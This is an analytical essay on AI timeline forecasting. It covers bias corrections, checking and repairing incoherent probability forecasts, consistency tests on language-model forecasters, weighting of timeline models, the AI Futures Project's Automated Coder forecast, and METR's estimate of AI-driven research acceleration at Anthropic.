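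*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar miss. In January 2026, Cotra extended METR's trend to forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. But the model could also at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours.

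There is also plenty of evidence against a general correction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought AI could plausibly reach a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, which did not happen. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days but without the large jumps he had considered possible. In the AI Digest survey, some benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published on Open Philanthropy's website, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey of 352 AI scientists and concludes that, overall, their predictions of specific milestones were "just right".

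Forecasters show no general tendency to underestimate technological progress outside AI either. In the XPT, superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Todd reports doing so by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. Among the 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026, both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Adding a further correction to such forecasts risks counting the same evidence twice.

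How much to correct depends on the effective number of past tests. Suppose twelve benchmark forecasts were too low by 10 points on average. Before seeing them, the analyst thought the forecasters' lasting bias was probably small, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, and expected the other errors on each question to have a standard deviation of 12. For normal errors, the best estimate of the lasting bias is

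10 × 16 / (16 + 144/m),

where m is again the effective number. If the twelve questions are independent, the correction is 5.7 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, m is 1.8 and the correction is only 1.7 points. The analyst should also widen the range in both directions, since a large shared error in one period suggests that another could follow, possibly with the opposite sign.

Benchmarks may share a bias of their own as measures of useful work, so a correction for benchmark scores should not automatically be applied to the date of transformative AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

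Naam finds a much larger gap. Extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes, which is based on OpenAI's internal research tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain because, as Naam acknowledges, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic, which has published less data, may be well ahead. But if even a small part of the gap is real, the link from benchmarks to the target needs a correction towards later dates, which could offset some or all of the correction towards faster benchmark progress.

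## Checking forecasts for incoherence and repairing it

An analyst who pools some forecasts and corrects others can end up with probabilities that contradict one another. Suppose the pooled forecasts give a milestone a 20% chance by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2032. The analyst raises the first figure to 35% because forecasters have been underestimating near-term progress, but leaves the second unchanged. The analyst now gives the milestone a higher chance by 2030 than by 2032, which is impossible.

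A set of probabilities is *coherent* if a single probability distribution over possible futures could produce all of them. An analyst can check this without waiting for any outcome, which is useful when the forecast event may be decades away.

### The checks

| Check | Rule | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates | The probability of arrival by a date never falls as the date moves later | 35% by 2030, 30% by 2032 |
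| Implication | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 40% for AI that can replace a company's whole research staff, 30% for AI that can replace its programmers |
| Exclusive outcomes | If exactly one outcome must happen, the probabilities sum to one | 40% each for slow, moderate and rapid progress |
| Joint events | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 50% for high revenue, 60% for the target if revenue is high, 20% for both |
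| Total probability | The overall probability lies between the conditional ones | The target has a 50% chance if revenue is high, 10% if not, and 55% overall |

The chances of two events also limit the chance that both happen. If A has a 70% chance and B has a 60% chance, the chance of both is at least 30% and at most 60%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) express ten rules of this kind as equations in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

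The checks work only if the forecasts use the same definitions and conditions. For example, LEAP's median AGI date of 2050 is conditional, so an analyst has to convert it before comparing it with an unconditional date.

Passing the checks is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who gave every AI milestone since 2022 a 1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening could have passed every check.

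### Tasks and occupations

The best-documented incoherence in AI forecasting comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI, which concerns every *task*. They asked others about the full automation of labour, which requires that machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The full-automation question also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The forecasts put it much later:

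| | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Different people answered the two questions, so each person's views could have been coherent. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and groups this large should give similar answers to equivalent questions. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Averaging the curves didn't cause the gap either. If everyone thought full automation was at least as likely as HLMI by every date, the averages would show the same order, apart from sampling and curve-fitting errors.

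Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but one of several possibilities they suggest is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who feared a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for full automation. By interpolation, the HLMI curve is probably near 30% in 2037, when the full-automation curve reaches 10%. Fear of disruption could therefore explain the whole gap only if respondents saw about a two-in-three chance of disruption by 2037.

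The questions also came in different contexts. Before the full-automation question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant.

Respondents may also have understood the questions differently. They may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or assumed that full automation meant employers replacing their workers. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake in their report on AGI forecasting, so respondents could have made it too. The report describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording rules that out.

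Wording can also change the forecast for a single event. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability of each milestone by then. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked for the years. The median for HLMI was 34 years away with fixed years but 17 with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. They used both wordings for full automation as well, so this effect does not explain the 69-year gap. But it suggests that a difference of a few years between surveys with different wording means little.

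### The Metaculus dates

Another apparent contradiction involves three questions on Metaculus. When *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* appeared, the platform's forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in April 2026 and a stronger form of general AI in January 2031, about 57 months later. But the forecast on the third question was only 25.82 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI.

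The title of that question suggests a higher bar than strong AGI, which would make the shorter gap even stranger. According to the post, the question used the same definition as the strong-AGI question, but it was unclear which definition of weak AGI it used. Commenters suggested that different people had answered the three questions, and that some had not kept their forecasts up to date.

Another commenter pointed out that the forecasts could differ even if the same people had answered every question coherently. The median gap between two events need not equal the gap between their median dates. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

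| | Years until weak AGI | Years until strong AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Second future | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Third future | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.7 | 8 | 3.3 |

The median dates are five years apart, but the median gap is two years. This is close to the Metaculus pattern, and the forecaster has made no mistake. The difference between the mean dates does equal the mean gap (8 − 4.7 = 3.3), but a forecaster who thinks an event may never happen cannot give a mean date.

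The three Metaculus figures therefore do not prove that anyone was incoherent. To test that, an analyst would need individual forecasters' answers to all three questions, along with matching definitions. The definitions also allow a system to pass the strong test before the weak one, because only the weak test requires it to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

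### How combining creates incoherence

Medians for exclusive outcomes may not add up to 100%, as in the earlier example of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The same can happen with dates. Suppose three forecasters divide the arrival of transformative AI among three periods:

| | By 2035 | 2036–2050 | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
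| Forecaster C | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

Taking the geometric mean of odds separately for each period is slightly worse, giving each period 29% and a total of 88%. The linear pool avoids the problem and gives each period a third, as does the logarithmic pool if the analyst applies it to all three periods together.

Taking medians of the cumulative probabilities also makes the combined forecast add up to 100%. The three forecasters give 60%, 10% and 30% for arrival by 2035, and 90%, 70% and 40% for arrival by 2050. The medians are 30% and 70%, which leaves 40% for the middle period, from 2035 to 2050, and 30% for the last. The middle period gets 40% instead of 30%, the median of the three forecasters' probabilities for that period.

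If the same people forecast both A and B, and each considers B at least as likely as A, the median for B will be at least as high as the median for A. Medians can therefore pass the first two checks in the earlier table and still fail the third.

Even the linear pool can fail if people skip questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give this example, where each forecaster answers two questions out of three:

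| | Event p | Event q | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | – |
| Bob | 60% | – | 40% |
| Chris | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |

Each person's answers are coherent, but the averages make both events together twice as likely as q alone. AI surveys often give each respondent only some of the questions. If the questions are assigned randomly and the groups are large, the resulting errors should be small. They could be much larger if experts choose which questions to answer, because those who skip a question may hold different views from those who answer it.

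### Moving to the nearest coherent set

One way to repair an incoherent set of forecasts is to replace it with the coherent set that minimises the sum of the squared changes. Predd and colleagues call this the coherent approximation principle and credit it to Osherson and Vardi. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* presents a method of this kind as a generalisation of linear averaging for panels whose members contradict themselves or skip questions.

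Suppose a survey gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and full automation only 20%. If HLMI implies full automation, the nearest coherent pair is 35% for each. The total squared error then falls in every possible outcome:

| Outcome by 2040 | Error before repair | Error after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.89 | 0.845 |
| Full automation only | 0.89 | 0.545 |
| Neither happens | 0.29 | 0.245 |

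To see why, we can plot the HLMI probability on one axis and the full-automation probability on the other. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts form the triangle with those corners. The point (0.5, 0.2) is outside the triangle. Moving it to the nearest point in the triangle, (0.35, 0.35), brings it closer to all three corners, so the repair reduces the total squared error whichever outcome occurs. The reduction is at least the squared distance moved, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

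In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove a more general result. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. Under any continuous proper rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible outcome, and no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. The best repair depends on the rule. With the logarithmic score, both probabilities in the example become 33% instead of 35%, because the repair takes the geometric mean of their odds.

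The result applies to the total error, so the repair can still make the forecast for one event worse. If both events happen, the squared error for HLMI rises from 0.25 to 0.42, while the squared error for full automation falls by a larger amount.

The assumed logical relation also has to be right, and Grace and colleagues note that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. If HLMI could arrive without full automation, and did, the repair would increase the total error from 0.29 to 0.545.

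A more common problem is that the repair treats both answers as equally mistaken. If respondents thought full automation meant adoption by employers, their 20% may be a sensible answer to a different question. Averaging it with the 50% for HLMI would then make the HLMI forecast worse, and a reader who sees 35% for both couldn't tell that anything went wrong.

Predd and colleagues weight each event by the number of people who forecast it. With 1,714 respondents for HLMI and 774 for full automation, both probabilities in the example would become 41%. More respondents reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a misunderstanding that many share. An analyst who finds a large contradiction should first look for its cause, ideally by asking some of the respondents both questions and having them explain their answers. Repair is better suited to small contradictions that look like noise.

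When forecasters are incoherent and also disagree, like the two influenza experts in Pettigrew's *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), the result can depend on whether we repair or average their forecasts first. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% for HLMI and 20% for full automation, and another gives 20% and 50%. Averaging first gives 35% for both, which is coherent. Repairing the first forecaster's numbers to 35% each and then averaging gives 27.5% for HLMI and 42.5% for full automation. Repairing first is better if the first forecaster made a mistake, because averaging first hides it.

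### How much repair has helped

Finding the exact nearest coherent set of forecasts becomes impractical when people forecast hundreds of related events. Predd and colleagues therefore repair small groups of forecasts, such as those for two events and their combination, and cycle through the groups until the numbers settle. For 1,598 events related to stocks, this took about 10 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, while an earlier method took several hours.

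They tested the method on five sets of forecasts by students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each person forecast 10 simple events and 24 combinations. The average Brier scores were:

| Subject | Original forecasts | Each person repaired | Simple average | Panel combined and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
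| Basketball game 1 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball game 2 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts reduced the error by 9 to 19%. Combining and repairing the whole panel's forecasts beat the simple average by 3 to 14%. Repair provably cannot worsen the Brier score, so the useful finding is the size of the gain. Repair also cannot supply missing knowledge. On the stock forecasts, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, almost as good as the repaired panel.

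Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, report larger gains. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts statistics about four fictional tribes and asked for the probability that a captured man belonged to each. The four probabilities should have summed to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% in one group and 177% in the other. People tend to give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole, which psychologists call an *unpacking effect*. A survey that asks separately about several routes to transformative AI could produce the same inflation.

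Repair reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging all 50 repaired forecasts reduced it to 9, a total improvement of 61%. Much of that improvement came from moving exaggerated numbers into a sensible range. When Mandel and colleagues repaired random numbers, the error fell from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as when they repaired the analysts' forecasts. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the four tribes, which averaging random numbers did not.

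The simplest repair for probabilities that should sum to one is to divide each by the total. In the same experiment, this method did slightly better than moving to the nearest coherent set, with an error of 13 points. It is also safer for unlikely events. Suppose an analyst's probabilities are 1%, 49% and 70%, which sum to 120%. The nearest coherent set is 0%, 39.5% and 60.5%, which makes the unlikely outcome impossible. Dividing by the total gives 0.8%, 40.8% and 58.3%.

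### Weighting forecasters by their coherence

If careful or knowledgeable people contradict themselves less, an analyst could give them more weight without needing a track record. Mandel and colleagues measure incoherence as the distance d from a person's answers to the nearest coherent set, and use the weight

w = e^(−5d).

A coherent forecaster gets a weight of 1. Someone who gives 50% for HLMI and 20% for full automation is 0.21 away from coherence and gets a weight of 0.35. Someone who answers 50% for each of four exclusive outcomes gets a weight of 0.08. This helps reduce the influence of people who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know.

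*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, the 2013 paper by Karvetski and others, reports that coherence weighting gave improvements of up to 30% over equal weights. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues re-analysed the 2013 data, which came from 58 students answering questions on 60 topics. For example, students gave separate probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. The reduction was up to 38.0% in another data set, where participants worked out probabilities from statistics they were given.

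These are the best results from many combinations of group size and weighting formula. In the experiment with intelligence analysts, coherence weighting did slightly worse than equal weights after everyone's answers had been repaired.

Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why the method can work. Solving some problems requires the rules of probability, so people who apply them correctly are both coherent and accurate. On factual questions, people who know the answer are automatically coherent. The method worked better when related questions were far apart, because students who were guessing could not easily remember their earlier answers and make the new ones fit.

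Nobody knows the date of transformative AI the way people know who first walked on the moon, so the second reason gives little support for weighting AI forecasters by coherence. Coherence might still identify people who reason carefully about probabilities, but on the factual questions, weighting people by their coherence on *other* topics helped little or not at all. Confident people with wrong beliefs can also be coherent, as can people who answer 50% to everything when the questions allow it. For AI forecasts, equal weights after repair are the safer default, perhaps with a closer look at anyone whose answers badly contradict each other.

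### Making parts and totals agree

Forecasts of quantities such as revenue have the equivalent problem when the total does not match the sum of its parts. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) gives retail sales by product and region as an example. An analyst can forecast only the parts and add them up, or forecast only the total and divide it among the parts. *Reconciliation* instead uses separate forecasts of both and adjusts them until they agree.

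Suppose forecasters expect three AI companies to have revenues of $15 billion, $10 billion and $2 billion, but a separate forecast puts the total at $33 billion. The parts add up to $27 billion, leaving a gap of $6 billion. The least-squares method makes the smallest squared changes, which means raising each company's forecast by $1.5 billion and lowering the total by the same amount. A method called MinT takes account of how accurate each forecast usually is. If the errors are independent, with variances of 9, 4 and 1 for the companies and 10 for the total, the results are:

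| | Original forecast | Least squares | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $15 billion | $16.5 billion | $17.25 billion |
| Company B | $10 billion | $11.5 billion | $11 billion |
| Company C | $2 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Total | $33 billion | $31.5 billion | $30.5 billion |

Least squares raises the smallest company's revenue forecast by 75%, which is hard to justify. MinT changes that forecast much less because it is more precise than the others. But MinT needs estimates of the error variances and correlations, and AI forecasters have few past outcomes to base them on.

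MinT also assumes that the original forecasts are unbiased. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Bayesian Modeling* (2023) mentions an alternative, ERM, which drops this assumption and is designed to minimise the squared error of the revised forecasts directly. Bias is a serious concern here because the AI Digest survey's median forecast for combined revenue was too low by almost half. If the forecasts for the companies and for the total are all too low, making them agree will leave them too low.

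Reconciliation suits components measured in the same unit, such as revenue by company or jobs by occupation. It cannot connect benchmark scores to transformative AI, because transformative AI is not a sum of those scores.

### Consistency checks on language models

Language models are easy to test for coherence because an analyst can ask them thousands of related questions. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, asking each question separately. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against a model's probabilities. They counted a violation if the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. By the same measure, giving 50% for HLMI and 20% for full automation is about ten times the threshold.

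The models often failed these checks. On questions from forecasting platforms, o1-mini's probabilities for an event and its opposite exceeded the inconsistency limit 58% of the time. Its answers to rephrased versions of the same question exceeded it 56% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues then compared models' incoherence with their Brier scores on resolved questions. Positive correlations mean that less coherent models were also less accurate:

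| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint events: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on the probability of both events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite sum to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The joint-events check predicted accuracy best on the platform questions and was among the best predictors on the news questions. The total-probability check, the rule an analyst uses to get from a component to the target, was a poor predictor, although it did better on the platform questions under a second measure of incoherence. These correlations are all uncertain because so few models were tested. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if coherence did not improve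 accuracy.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes 3,000 checks based on questions that will resolve by 2028. An analyst could write similar checks for questions about AI milestones, and discard models whose answers are badly inconsistent before pooling the rest. This would not remove errors that the models share, and a model that always answers 50% would still pass the checks for opposites, rephrased questions and total probability.

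Screening forecasts for incoherence may work better than repairing them. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the checks used for the repair, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

This is consistent with the mathematical result, because that result concerns the total error across all the related questions, while Paleka and colleagues scored accuracy on the original questions. If a model gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%, the repair lowers the event's probability to 60%. That helps if the 50% came from useful extra reasoning, but it makes the forecast worse if the event happens and the 50% came from misreading the word "not".

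## Weighting whole timeline models and testing the result

Coherent timeline models can give dates for transformative AI that are decades apart. An analyst who uses several has to decide how much weight to give each. Transformative AI has never happened, so the models have no record of predicting it that could determine the weights, and forecasters have set them by judgment.

### Early weights

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using six comparisons with biology called "anchors". Cotra gave 5% of the weight to the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, 10% to all the computation in the brain's evolution, and 10% to training an AI with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Another 65% went to training brain-sized AIs on short tasks (20%), medium ones (30%) or long ones (15%). Cotra kept the last 10%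 for the possibility that none of the anchors was right.

The anchors ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, according to a 2023 review by Epoch AI, and the combined forecast had a median of 2052. This wide range did not protect the forecast against errors in the rest of the model, because all the anchors shared its projections of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. In a retrospective that a reader quotes under Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra was close on prices and spending but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, training becomes 3.7 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 243 times as efficient at the actual rate.

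Epoch AI's review put weights on whole models. Eight staff members estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to sum to one and then averaged them:

| Model | Average weight | Range across staff | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors (AI research as a long run of failed trials) | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% |
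| Phase transitions (past jumps in economic growth) | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% |
| Insights (the rate of major discoveries) | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% |

Epoch AI pooled the models linearly because it treated each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold. This gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2089. For judgment-based forecasts, it used the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already considered all the evidence they knew of. The forecasting team Samotsvety got 40% of the weight, Metaculus 23%, Cotra's personal forecast 17%, Holden Karnofsky's 12% and a survey of AI researchers 8%. The pooled median of these forecasts was 2045, 44 years earlier than the models' median.

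Epoch AI warns that its totals are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling rule. For the probability of transformative AI by 2050, the weights seem to matter more. With the rounded probabilities in the table, the linear pool gives 29% and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%. A linear pool would give 41% with the weights of the staff member who most favoured biological anchors, and 16% with the weights of the one who least favoured them. For the judgment forecasts, both rules give 57%. The pooling rule probably matters most for very late dates, since some of the models have medians after 2100 and one has a median after 3000.

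The reasoning behind the linear pool assumes that exactly one model is right. Scaling the weights to sum to one excludes the possibility that all five are wrong, which Cotra's 10% had allowed for. The two sets of forecasts also overlap, because Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of the biological-anchors model.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By 2026 there was far more data on AI progress, and forecasters could aim at a nearer milestone. In August, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, the coding AI that a leading company would keep over its human engineers. Their model projects *effective compute*, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. To get a date, they also need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and they estimate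 that in three ways:

- **Time horizon.** They extend the trend in METR's measurements to the task length they think an Automated Coder would need.
- **Coding uplift.** Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate its present value and its growth rate, and the model works out when AI could do the whole range of coding tasks alone.
- **Revenue.** They fit a curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index to the revenue of the leading AI developer. They then guess how much revenue that company would have when it reached the milestone.

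The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because the level of uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer than the corresponding time horizon or revenue. Uplift also seems to grow more nearly exponentially than the time horizon as effective compute increases, so the forecast date depends less on whether the trend accelerates, which is disputed. However, the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and more informative about coding than revenue is.

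All three methods require considerable judgment. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. With his four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. In the historical fit, revenue grows tenfold for every 15-point rise in the capability index, which was rising by 15 points a year. That implies tenfold annual growth, but the authors expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth as their median for the current rate.

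### The uplift extrapolation

The AI Futures Project also published a simpler version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. It assumes that the excess uplift, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. If U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

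| Change | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The present uplift matters more than the required uplift, which nobody has observed. Researchers have tried to measure the present uplift, with very different results. The values 1.04 and 1.2 are the ends of the range from a METR study. METR thought both were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The value 4 is the geometric mean from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate of 1.7 by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covered all AI research work, not just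 coding.

The doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the true figure was longer. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, since the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. If staff always exaggerate the excess by the same proportion, the doubling time is still right, but the estimate of present uplift is too high and the forecast date is too early.

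A commenter on the August update questioned whether any level of uplift is enough. If AI does 95% of an engineer's work instantly and people still have to do the other 5%, the work goes 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's threshold. But a company that dismissed its engineers would finish nothing. The full model mostly avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The simple version has only the threshold of 20 in place of that assumption.

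### From the mixture to each author's forecast

Each author chose personal weights for the three methods, and the model combined them in a weighted mixture, which is a linear pool. The authors then adjusted the results by judgment. Lifland and colleagues give these final forecasts, which assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
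| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo changed the model's output least, moving the date one month earlier and narrowing the range slightly. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One reason was that AI's unreliable judgment and imperfect alignment could become the main obstacle to coding without people, even as its technical skill keeps improving.

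Lifland moved the date later because training data might hold progress back more than the model assumes, and because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. Adjusting for undiscovered mistakes has some support from experience, since Lifland had also moved the *AI 2027* forecast later than its model's date and came to think the later date was more accurate. Lifland made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model had been tested more.

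Averaging the three authors' curves gives about a two-in-three chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but the average doesn't show how widely they disagree about the later years. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentile dates are a little over three years apart, while Lifland's are 43 years apart, although both started from the same model.

### What agreement between the methods is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had reached "basically the same answer, independently" and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, so he had not simply adjusted one method to match another.

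The authors acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs. Even without seeing the results, people who have worked on timelines for years can often tell roughly what date an input will lead to.

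All three methods also use the same model to turn required effective compute into a date, so an error in its forecast of computing power or algorithmic progress would shift all the dates together. Anthropic was an important source for both the uplift and the revenue estimates. The same three people chose the inputs. They read the same research and sometimes deferred to one another.

Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of 24 months, made up of a shared error of 20 months and a method-specific error of about 13 months. Averaging the three methods reduces the standard deviation only to about 21 months. Even if their agreement convinced an analyst that the method-specific errors were zero, the shared 20 months would remain. A shared error moves all three dates together, so the methods would agree equally well whether it was zero or three years.

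Bias in the choice of inputs weakens the evidence further. An analyst might give the forecast an even chance of being roughly right and expect the methods to agree 80% of the time if it is. If the methods would agree only 20% of the time when the forecast is wrong, their agreement raises the probability that it is right to 80%. If shared assumptions would make them agree 60% of the time when it is wrong, the probability rises only to 57%. Kokotajlo's "somewhat more confident" is reasonable if it means an increase of about seven percentage points.

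Kokotajlo's fourth piece of evidence was that events had moved at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. At that speed the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. This adds some information about how fast AI has progressed. But the scenario's date came from an earlier forecast by many of the same people, so adjusting it for the slower pace keeps any errors in that forecast.

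### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence contradicted the model. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

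The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. This lower estimate could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

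METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

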